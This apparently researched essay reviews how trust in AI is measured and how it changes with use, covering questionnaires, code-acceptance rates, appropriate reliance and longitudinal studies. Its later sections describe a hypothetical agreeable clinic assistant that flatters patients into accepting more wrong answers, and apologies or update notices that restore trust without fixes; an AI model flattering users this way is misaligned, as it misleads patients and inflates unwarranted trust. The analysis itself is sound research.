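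The two factors could also result from the wording of the questionnaire. All the trust statements are positive and all the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative wording. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could split the answers into two groups, but reply that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that the two were related differently to people's moods. Positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings had a correlation of 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. If distrust were simply trust reversed, each kind of feeling would correlate equally strongly with both, in opposite directions. However, people who tend to choose high numbers whatever the question would also produce these differences. A version with some negative statements about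 trust and some positive ones about distrust would help to settle the matter.

The experiment also can't show whether either score predicts how people behave, because participants only watched videos. They rated the risk in the good chatbot's scenario at 8 out of 100. Vereschak and colleagues, who think trust requires having something to lose, might say that these participants were reporting confidence rather than trust.

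### What a single score can hide

The usual single score is:

(7 × average trust rating + 5 × (8 − average distrust rating)) ÷ 12

Suppose a patient has never used the clinic's assistant and answers 2 to everything because she has no reason to trust or distrust it. Her score is (14 + 30) ÷ 12, or 3.67. Another patient has used it for a year. She finds it very good at explaining leaflets but is sure it recommends scans for profit, so her trust ratings average 5 and her distrust ratings 6.2. Her score is (35 + 9) ÷ 12, which is also 3.67. The clinic could show the first patient what the assistant does, but to satisfy the second it would have to address the assistant's scan recommendations.

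Studies that reported a single score can still be useful, because a single score usually shows large differences. The averages that Scharowski and colleagues report would give the good chatbot a single score of about 5.0 and the bad one 2.5, so a researcher would still have noticed which one people preferred.

Small effects and findings of "no effect" are less reliable. If an explanation of the assistant's reasoning raised patients' trust by 0.5 but also raised their distrust by 0.7, the single score wouldn't change. A researcher would report that explanations made no difference, even though they had given patients more reasons both to use the assistant and to be careful with it. This could explain some of the mixed evidence on explanations. Researchers who kept the answers to each statement can still calculate separate trust and distrust scores, but readers can't do so from the published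 average alone.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* is less critical of the questionnaire. It describes two experiments, each with 270 people, who read about AI systems that performed well or badly, or that treated users fairly or unfairly. The answers again formed two factors, but the researchers considered the questionnaire fit to measure trust as a whole. They relied on its high *internal consistency*, which means that people who gave high ratings on some statements tended to do so on the others, once ratings of the negative statements were reversed. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was 0.94 out of a possible 1.

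A high alpha is weak evidence that the statements measure a single quality, though. With 12 statements, alpha reaches 0.94 when the average correlation between them is about 0.57. The average would be that high if statements correlated at 0.70 within the trust and distrust groups and at only 0.45 between them, as one would expect if trust and distrust were two related qualities.

The researchers also argue, more convincingly, that the two factors may come from the negative wording or may both be parts of one broader kind of trust. If so, a single score would lose little information. But reporting both scores has no drawback, and anyone who wants a single score can calculate it from them.

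### Custom questions and quick ratings

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports that Kohn and colleagues found 30 questionnaires about trust in automation, but that researchers most often used their own measures instead, many of them a single question. Kohn and colleagues warn that an untested measure may capture a different part of trust from the one the researcher meant to study. An experiment might then miss a real effect or produce a result that others can't repeat.

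Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, found that published trust questionnaires vary greatly in how well they were validated, so choosing a published one isn't enough. They also mapped the questionnaires' terms onto one another to show where two names refer to the same quality. The map helps researchers compare results, but it can't make up for inadequate testing.

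Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 45 journal articles that measured trust in AI with more than one question. Although this requirement excluded the crudest measures, 13 articles gave no clear definition of trust, and three measured trustworthiness rather than trust. Nearly all covered rational grounds for trust, such as competence, and 24 also covered qualities that can create an emotional bond, such as benevolence.

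The participants also had different things in mind when they answered. In 13 of the studies they carried out a task with an AI system, and in 14 they recalled a system they had used. In nine they read a scenario, and in the other nine they were asked about their general idea of AI. A score of 5 is evidence about the assistant if it comes from a patient who has just used it, but the same score might be based on a film if the person was thinking of AI in general.

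Researchers have good reason to prefer short measures, because responding to 12 statements interrupts whatever the participant is doing. A nurse who had to complete the whole questionnaire after every answer from the assistant would soon stop reading the statements carefully. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* therefore proposes a version with three statements: the user is confident in the assistant, it is reliable, and she can trust it.

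People who read about a better or fairer assistant scored higher on this version too. But none of the three statements is about honesty or motives. If patients suspected that the assistant was selling scans, their scores would probably fall, but the clinic wouldn't learn why. All three statements are also positive, so the short version can't distinguish distrust from a lack of trust.

*Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2025) compared how well single questions, questionnaires and trust games detect changes in trust. In the study, 228 people used a simulated AI system to invest in the stock market. Only the questionnaires detected changes in trust. The trust games followed changes in reliance instead.

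Researchers would most like to repeat the quick question, but it was not sensitive enough. Whether a single question can detect a change in trust may depend on how big the change is. Operators of Lee and Moray's simulated milk plant gave a single rating after each trial, and those ratings fell sharply when a pump failed. A single question can apparently detect a sudden drop like that, but it may miss the slow loss of confidence that follows a series of slightly bad investments. The three-statement questionnaire might be a useful compromise, but its developers compared groups who had read different descriptions rather than following the same people as their trust changed.

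### A questionnaire for language models

Some researchers think language models need their own trust questionnaire, because older ones were written for machines that don't hold conversations. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed the Trust-In-LLMs Index in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight statements, tested them on respondents simulated by GPT-4, and then surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, 521 of whom had used a language model.

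They dropped two statements and grouped the remaining six into two factors. "Closeness" covers feelings, such as dismay at having to do without language models. "Reliance" includes depending on them at work and trusting them more than people. The validation figures look excellent. In a separate group of respondents, the RMSEA was 0.046 and the CFI 0.995, both better than the targets that the Jian questionnaire did not easily meet. Cronbach's alpha was 0.893 for closeness and 0.781 for reliance.

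Those figures show that the answers fit the proposed pattern, but not that the pattern is trust. One statement is about investing plenty of time in improving one's prompts, which a programmer might do because she doesn't trust the model to understand a careless request. Another says that the user trusts the results overall but always has the last word. People who agreed with the other statements tended to agree with this one too, and De Duro and colleagues suggest that they may have responded only to its first half.

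One of the two statements they dropped was that language models mostly perform tasks competently and precisely, without hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). They removed it because it was related to both factors. That is a sound statistical reason, but the trust questionnaire now has no direct question about accuracy, which the clinic would want to ask about first.

The two factors are also hard to tell apart. Their correlation was 0.94 in the final test, although De Duro and colleagues had earlier treated 0.85 as the limit for keeping factors separate. They kept both largely because theories of trust between coworkers distinguish feelings from rational judgement, but Jian and colleagues merged trust and distrust because of a similarly strong correlation. Factor analysis can narrow down the number of factors, but researchers still use their idea of trust to decide how many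 to report.

The name "reliance" could also mislead readers. Most research on automation uses the word for behaviour, but here it means a person's agreement with three statements. A reader might therefore combine this score with a record of how often people followed an AI's advice, which would mix an attitude with an action.

### Why accepted code is not trust

Software companies can calculate acceptance rates without giving users a questionnaire, because a coding assistant records whether the programmer accepts or rejects the code it suggests. Baltes and colleagues report that some articles with co-authors employed by companies that profit from adoption treated a high acceptance rate as a sign of trust.

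They object that trust is an attitude, and that many other things affect whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, including time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake. They also point out that many developers doubt the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway. Even if acceptance rates did measure trust, they wouldn't show whether that trust was calibrated, because they don't distinguish good code from bad.

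An invented example shows how far acceptance and trust can diverge. A programmer receives 100 suggestions a week, 60 of them right. When she checks them, she recognises all the right code and catches three-quarters of the wrong code. In an ordinary week she checks everything. In the week before a deadline she has time to check only 20, with the usual mix of right and wrong, and accepts the other 80 unread. Later the company installs a better assistant, and she has time to check everything again. Her opinion of the assistant stays the same throughout.

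| | Ordinary week | Deadline week | Ordinary week, better assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 60 | 60 | 92 |
| Suggestions checked | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Right suggestions accepted | 60 | 60 | 92 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 10 | 34 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 70% | 94% | 94% |

The deadline raises the acceptance rate by 24 percentage points and more than triples the amount of wrong code she accepts, though her attitude hasn't changed. The better assistant leads to the same 94% acceptance rate, but she accepts almost no wrong code. A manager who saw only that rate couldn't tell whether to delay the release.

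When she checks every suggestion, she depends on the assistant very little, and the acceptance rate mostly reflects the quality of the suggestions and her skill at spotting errors. The share of suggestions she accepts unread would be a better measure of reliance, since it rises from zero to 80% in the deadline week. But it still wouldn't measure trust, because the deadline caused the rise.

Baltes and colleagues still want researchers to use acceptance data. They cite Schmidt and others, who argue that behaviour can be a useful proxy for trust when researchers compare groups. Suppose a company randomly gave half its programmers a version of a coding assistant that displayed its confidence in each suggestion. If both groups had the same deadlines and received code of the same quality, a difference in acceptance rates couldn't come from time pressure or code quality. But the display might have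 changed how carefully programmers checked the suggestions rather than how much they trusted the assistant, so the researchers would also need to ask them about their trust.

Acceptance can also influence trust. Baltes and colleagues describe a study by Wang and others in which a dashboard showed programmers their own acceptance rates. The dashboard helped them match their expectations to the assistant's ability. In the model by Mayer and colleagues, the acceptance rate would then be an outcome that feeds back into the user's judgement of the assistant.

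### The case for measuring behaviour

Baltes and colleagues concede that survey answers can't capture the moment when someone makes herself vulnerable, a weakness that behavioural measures don't share. A patient can rate the assistant 7 out of 7 without risking anything, and she may behave quite differently when it tells her to ignore a pain in her chest. A clinic mainly concerned with whether patients come to harm needs to know what they do.

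*Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) found that reported trust and reliance were distinct in AI-assisted decisions and recommends evaluating them separately. Studies that record only people's intentions can't show whether the two are distinct. In the experiments with 270 people each, a statistical model that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use an AI system. But the participants had only read about the systems, and the questions about intention, such as whether they would follow the system's recommendation, were close in meaning to the questions about trust.

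Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that researchers should measure *appropriate reliance* rather than reliance alone. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Counting how often people agree with the AI can't separate these, because the count includes cases where they would have given the same answer without it.

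Most of the 22 studies in their review dealt with this by asking people to decide in steps. The participant gives her own answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Suppose a nurse at the clinic does this for 100 patients, deciding whether each one can wait:

| First answers | Cases | What the nurse does next | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse and assistant both right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
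| Nurse wrong, assistant right | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Nurse right, assistant wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer in 8 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her final answer agrees with the assistant in 87 cases, but this overstates her reliance on it, because in 60 of them she had already reached the same answer on her own. The 40 cases where they first disagreed are more informative. She accepts the assistant's correction 75% of the time when she is wrong, but resists its mistakes only 40% of the time when she is right. She ends up with 73 right answers, compared with 70 on her own and 90 if she had always chosen correctly between her answer and the assistant's.

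The clinic can see from these figures that the nurse needs help recognising the assistant's mistakes, which a trust score alone wouldn't have revealed. Encouraging her to trust the assistant more might lead her to accept the five corrections she rejected, but she could also give up her own answer in some of the eight cases where she was right to keep it.

The method works only when researchers know the right answers, which the clinic may not learn for months. It also changes the task, because a nurse who has to answer first may think harder than one who just reads the assistant's advice. Twenty of the 22 studies included novices, and only two included people with expertise in the subject or experience with the AI, so the results may not carry over to nurses.

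Measuring behaviour does not end the disagreement over definitions either. Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies and called the field's concepts fragmented. The studies' attempts to improve appropriate reliance had mixed results, with seven reporting a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect.

Researchers can measure both attitude and behaviour, but one measurement can interfere with the other. In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) investigated whether completing a trust questionnaire affects how much people then depend on AI. Psychologists call this kind of influence the question-behaviour effect. A patient who has just rated whether the assistant is "deceptive" may read its next answer more suspiciously. To check for this, the clinic could give the questionnaire to a random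 half of its patients before they use the assistant and to the other half afterwards, then compare how often each group follows the assistant's advice.

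## After the first encounter: how trust in AI changes with use

A survey of the clinic's patients after their first chat with the assistant is a useful guide to the following months only if their trust stays about the same. Researchers have doubted for years that it does. In 2016 Holliday and others objected to measuring trust only once, at the end of a task, and tracked it while people used an intelligent system. In 2020 Nourani and others varied whether people saw an image classifier's mistakes early or late. Early mistakes lowered experts' trust for the rest of the session, while novices tended to over-rely on the classifier because they couldn't spot its errors. In 2021 Tolmeijer and others brought people back for several sessions to see whether a system could recover from a bad first impression. Two newer studies used systems that can write code or essays on request, which none of the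 earlier systems could do. Average trust rose in both studies, but people lost trust far more often in one than in the other.

### A programming assistant over ten days

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 students on an advanced software engineering course in San Diego. The students used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions about it. About half had never tried Copilot before. They worked on the simple code editor that comes with Python, a real program of about 23,500 lines.

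The students completed the same six-statement questionnaire near the start of an 80-minute lecture, at the end of it, and after a ten-day project in which each student used Copilot to add a feature to the editor. During the lecture, the instructor explained how language models work, demonstrated Copilot's features and some of its mistakes, and gave the students 13 minutes to try a small task with it. In the last two surveys, the students also answered a direct question about whether their trust had changed.

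| Change in trust | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 49.3% (35 students) | 39.4% (28) |
| Stayed the same | 33.8% (24) | 23.9% (17) |
| Fell | 16.9% (12) | 36.6% (26) |

The shift towards falling trust was statistically significant, but even after the project slightly more students reported a rise in trust than a fall. The average rating for "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 out of 5 to 3.08 and then 3.15, and neither increase was significant. The average doesn't show that the students had split into two groups of nearly equal size, one reporting more trust and the other less.

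A rise in trust during the lecture poorly predicted how trust changed after the project. Of the 35 students who reported a rise during the lecture, 17 reported another after the project and 14 reported a fall. Of the other 36 students, 11 reported a rise after the project and 12 reported a fall.

It's also doubtful how much of the early rise was trust. The biggest change during the lecture was in students' agreement that they knew what Copilot would do next, which rose from 2.59 to 3.58. They had just spent ten minutes hearing how such systems work. Their agreement that they trusted Copilot's output fell from 3.18 to 3.06, though this could be chance. The study had no group that used Copilot without the lecture, so it can't separate the effect of using Copilot from that of the lecture.

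After the project, 57% of the students whose trust had risen mentioned Copilot's correct code, and 54% of those whose trust had fallen mentioned its incorrect code. More than a third of the students said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do part of the work. One complained that it couldn't find the right file to change even with access to the whole program. Yet the students also agreed more than before that its output was as good as a highly competent person's. Shah and colleagues suggest that students had watched it do some hard things well and fail at others. If so, some may have been learning which jobs to give it, which Lee and See would count as progress. The questionnaire couldn't show this because its questions were about Copilot as a whole.

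### A writing assistant over 23 minutes

Falling trust was much rarer in a study of essay writing. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with help from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. All had used a language model in the past month. They had up to half an hour, and the median writer took 23 minutes. Before sending each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them in the task and how confident they were that they could complete it alone.

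Trust rose by 0.111 points per turn, while confidence fell by 0.115. Participants took 4.67 turns on average, so trust typically rose by about half a point over the session.

Park and colleagues counted a change in trust as reliable only if it was at least two points, because smaller changes could be noise. By that standard, trust rose for 47 people and fell for three. Those whose trust rose had started at 4.00 on average, compared with 5.96 for those whose trust stayed stable.

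Some of that difference comes from how trust was measured. On a seven-point scale, nobody who starts at 6 or 7 can rise by two points. People who give an unusually low first rating also tend to give a more typical one next time, whatever the AI does. And the first question was about language models in general, while the later ones were about the model on the screen, so people with a low opinion of the technology may just have found this model better than they expected.

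In the same data, trust before the task was a decent guide to trust after it for most writers. Park and colleagues' categories add up to 252 of the 302 participants, about five in six, whose trust ended within one point of where it began. But the task took only half an hour, and none of the writers was new to language models.

### Whether the errors show

Trust fell for more than a third of the programmers but for only 1% of the writers. Part of the gap comes from how a fall in trust was counted, because a programmer only had to say that her trust had fallen, while a writer's rating had to drop by at least two points. But the programmers could also discover mistakes much more easily. If Copilot's code was wrong, the new menu item didn't appear or didn't work, and they had to find out why. A weak argument doesn't stop an essay from working in this way. The writers could have looked up a doubtful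 fact, but they were under time pressure, and nobody marked their essays until they had finished rating the model.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on simulated systems whose accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. In one version, people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which the system had tried to mark every human face. Their estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the third. In another version, the system labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the words behind its choice, and people thought it was getting more accurate.

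Honeycutt and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a missed face is obvious, while people can reasonably disagree about which words best identify a passage. But the two versions also differed in length and material, and after each round participants estimated accuracy rather than trust.

The length of use could also matter. Ten days gives a tool more chances to fail than 23 minutes, and the students' project was harder than their exercise in the lecture. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people write essays over ten days and return marked copies to half the writers. If trust fell only among those who saw their marks, visible errors would be the cause.

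Patients who use the clinic's assistant are mostly in the same position as the essay writers, so their trust may well rise with use whether or not the advice is good.

### How much anyone knows about weeks and months

Long-term studies of trust in AI are rare. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, and describes only one that analysed long-term use. The review searched for studies of design features, so the count may not hold for the whole field. But *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of trust in artificial agents, also found that researchers rarely use longitudinal methods. They more often measure trust more than once during a single task, as in 63% of the studies in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*.

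Long-term studies of AI use are hard to run. In *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) mention the work of recruiting participants, keeping them, and fixing bugs while the study runs. They say the effort is worthwhile because early excitement about a new tool can distort a one-off test, and because people later find uses for it that its designers never planned.

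Losing participants can skew a study's results as well as strain its budget, since people who have lost trust in a system have the most reason to stop using it. Surveys of existing users have the same problem. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) found that students who used the chatbot more than once a week trusted it more than other students did (3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85). Perhaps use builds trust, trust leads to use, or the disappointed students had already cut back. One interviewee had at first trusted ChatGPT to gather information, then looked up its references and found that they didn't exist.

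The few longer studies offer hints about how trust changes with use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had any information about them. Errors in relationship advice are also hard to see.

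Kahr and others studied logistics professionals at work, who came to trust an AI system over time although they knew it was imperfect. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), which summarises the study, their long-term trust depended partly on whether the system was transparent and consistent. This suggests that experienced people can keep using an AI system they know is flawed without ignoring its flaws.

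*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people about AI in three waves. Respondents increasingly considered AI reliable, but their views on reliability, data safety and ethical use grew further apart, so a single trust score would have described those views less and less well. However, the waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, so they did not include exactly the same people, which may explain the changes in opinion.

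Trials lasting three to twelve weeks have mostly studied outcomes other than how trust changes. The examples described in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) concern loneliness, intimacy, dependence and people's relationships with each other, so a clinic can't learn from them whether patients get better at judging medical answers. *The dynamics of human trust in AI* (Song and Hu, 2026) still describes the way trust evolves as a "black box".

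A more radical view is that trust is the wrong thing to track. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), based on ethnographic research, finds "scant evidence" of trust behaviours in everyday use of conversational AI, and argues that older theories of trust in machines may no longer explain what people do. But few researchers have followed everyday users for long, so the evidence could equally be scarce because hardly anyone has looked.

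### After a mistake

Only two of the 33 studies in the review by Abramson and colleagues varied the AI's errors. One found that late errors damaged trust more, and the other found that early errors did. Both found that trust can recover fairly quickly if the system then performs well. One also found that an error in a high-stakes system made trust collapse, whereas people often forgave the same error when little was at stake.

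People may keep relying on a system after their trust in it drops. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes an experiment by Klingbeil and others in which errors reduced reported trust modestly and reliance even less. None of the six studies in that review formally tested whether people adjusted their reliance to the system's accuracy over time, so they don't show how large a drop would have been appropriate.

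Outside the laboratory, reactions to errors vary widely. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false statements by chatbots. Of those who used chatbots, 49% said their trust hadn't changed, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. A few seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a false statement.

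The 49% whose trust didn't change may still have learned something. Some participants had been sceptical from the start and expected errors, so seeing one gave them no reason to change their minds. Others adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted the answers completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but at "more like 70-80%" when the answer had to be correct.

Researchers call attempts to win back trust, such as an apology or an explanation, *trust repair*. According to the review of six studies, De Visser and others argue that repairing trust may require different information from what created it. They also note that users may blame a failure on a temporary outside cause, which slows their loss of trust.

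Repairing a user's trust in an AI can do harm if the underlying fault hasn't been fixed. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant gives a patient the wrong dose, apologises, and regains her trust before the clinic has fixed the fault. The apology would count as a success on the usual questionnaires, which compare trust before and after the repair, but the patient is now more likely to accept the next wrong dose.

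### A different model under the same name

So far, the assistant has stayed the same while the patient's opinion of it changed. If the company replaces the assistant's language model, she will have no experience with the new system but will still have the confidence she gained from using the old one.

People are not good at noticing when an AI system gets better or worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and others in which users often kept their trust after an update made a system worse. In an earlier version of the face-marking experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues made the system improve, stay the same or get worse over the three rounds. This had no significant effect on participants' responses, so the researchers dropped it from the later design. Each round had only 30 images, and a patient might notice a bigger change over more questions, though she wouldn't be looking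 for one and doesn't know the right answers.

It isn't clear how much telling users about an update helps their trust. *Assessing Policy Updates* also cites Pareek and others, who found that just notifying users of an update can help to repair trust after failures. Honeycutt and colleagues told some participants that the system was updating itself in response to their corrections, and added a 45-second pause for the supposed update. This made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy. Perhaps a notice matters mainly when people remember a recent failure and want a reason to think it won't recur. In that case a company could use a notice to win back trust without having fixed anything, because users can't tell from "we have updated the assistant" whether it got better.

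Updates also complicate the research. A three-month study may begin with one model and end with another, so a fall in trust could reflect either the users' growing experience or a worse model. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of 30 years of research, recommends that researchers state which version they tested. Park and colleagues did, so readers at least know that the figure of 0.111 points per turn was measured with GPT-4.1.

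### A design that wins on the first day

Designers can raise early trust by making an assistant agree with its users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a model as more capable and more moral when it told them they were right, though the effects were modest. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four chatbot personas. Participants trusted the "objective" persona less than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26), but their trust in the two flattering personas did not differ significantly from their trust in the ordinary one. A company may therefore gain little trust by adding flattery, but lose some by removing the usual friendliness.

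Suppose the clinic tests two versions of its assistant. The plain version corrects patients who have misjudged their symptoms. The agreeable version often goes along with them, so more of its answers are wrong. Over a month a patient asks 40 questions, and on the first and last days the clinic asks her what percentage of the answers she expects to be right. (This is only one part of trust, but it has the same units as accuracy.)

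This example assumes that the user judges each version of the AI by counting its right and wrong answers, and that her first impression carries as much weight as ten answers. She counts every answer as right unless she notices an error. She notices most of the plain version's errors because they contradict what she thought, which leads her to check. She misses most of the agreeable version's errors because they match her own mistaken beliefs.

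| | Plain version | Agreeable version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 32 of 40 (80%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Errors she notices | 6 of 8 | 2 of 12 |
| Her estimate on the first day | 70% | 80% |
| Her estimate after a month | 82% | 92% |
| Her estimate after a month if a doctor points out every error | 78% | 72% |

Her final estimate for the plain version is (7 + 34) ÷ 50, or 82%. On the first day, her estimate was ten points too low for the plain version and ten points too high for the agreeable one. After a month, it is two points too high for the plain version and 22 points too high for the agreeable one.

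A second survey wouldn't reveal the problem, since the agreeable version still gets the higher score. The clinic would have to compare the scores with the assistant's actual accuracy. It could also bring the estimates close to the truth by showing patients their errors, as in the last row of the table.

First impressions matter little here. The two versions end ten points apart, but only two of those points come from the better start, and the other eight come from errors the patient never noticed.

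### What the first encounter still decides

A researcher who studies initial trust has two good replies. The first is that a patient who distrusts the assistant on the first day may never come back, and a study of regular users would then leave her out. Park and colleagues, for instance, recruited only people who already used language models. If the assistant is good, she misses out on its benefits and has no chance to learn that her distrust was mistaken.

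Early beliefs also affect what people learn from experience. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites Cooper and others, who argue that trust depends on users' expectations as well as on outcomes. Something similar happened among the programming students. Of the 17 whose trust didn't change during the project, about five said this was because Copilot had performed as they expected.

The example of the two assistants fixed in advance how many errors the patient would notice, so it left out how trust affects checking. Suppose instead that a reassuring welcome page raises her first estimate of the plain version from 70% to 80%, so she checks fewer answers and notices only three of its eight errors. Her estimate after a month would be (8 + 37) ÷ 50, or 90%, instead of 82%. Two of the eight extra points come directly from the better first impression, and the other six come from her checking less.

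Nobody has shown that patients behave like this, and the experiment by Nourani and others suggests that it would depend on their expertise. Experts who saw the classifier succeed at first still adjusted their trust when it later made mistakes. Novices had trouble recognising the mistakes, and most patients are novices. The clinic could test this by showing the welcome page to a random half of its new patients and recording how often each group checks an answer with a nurse over the next month.
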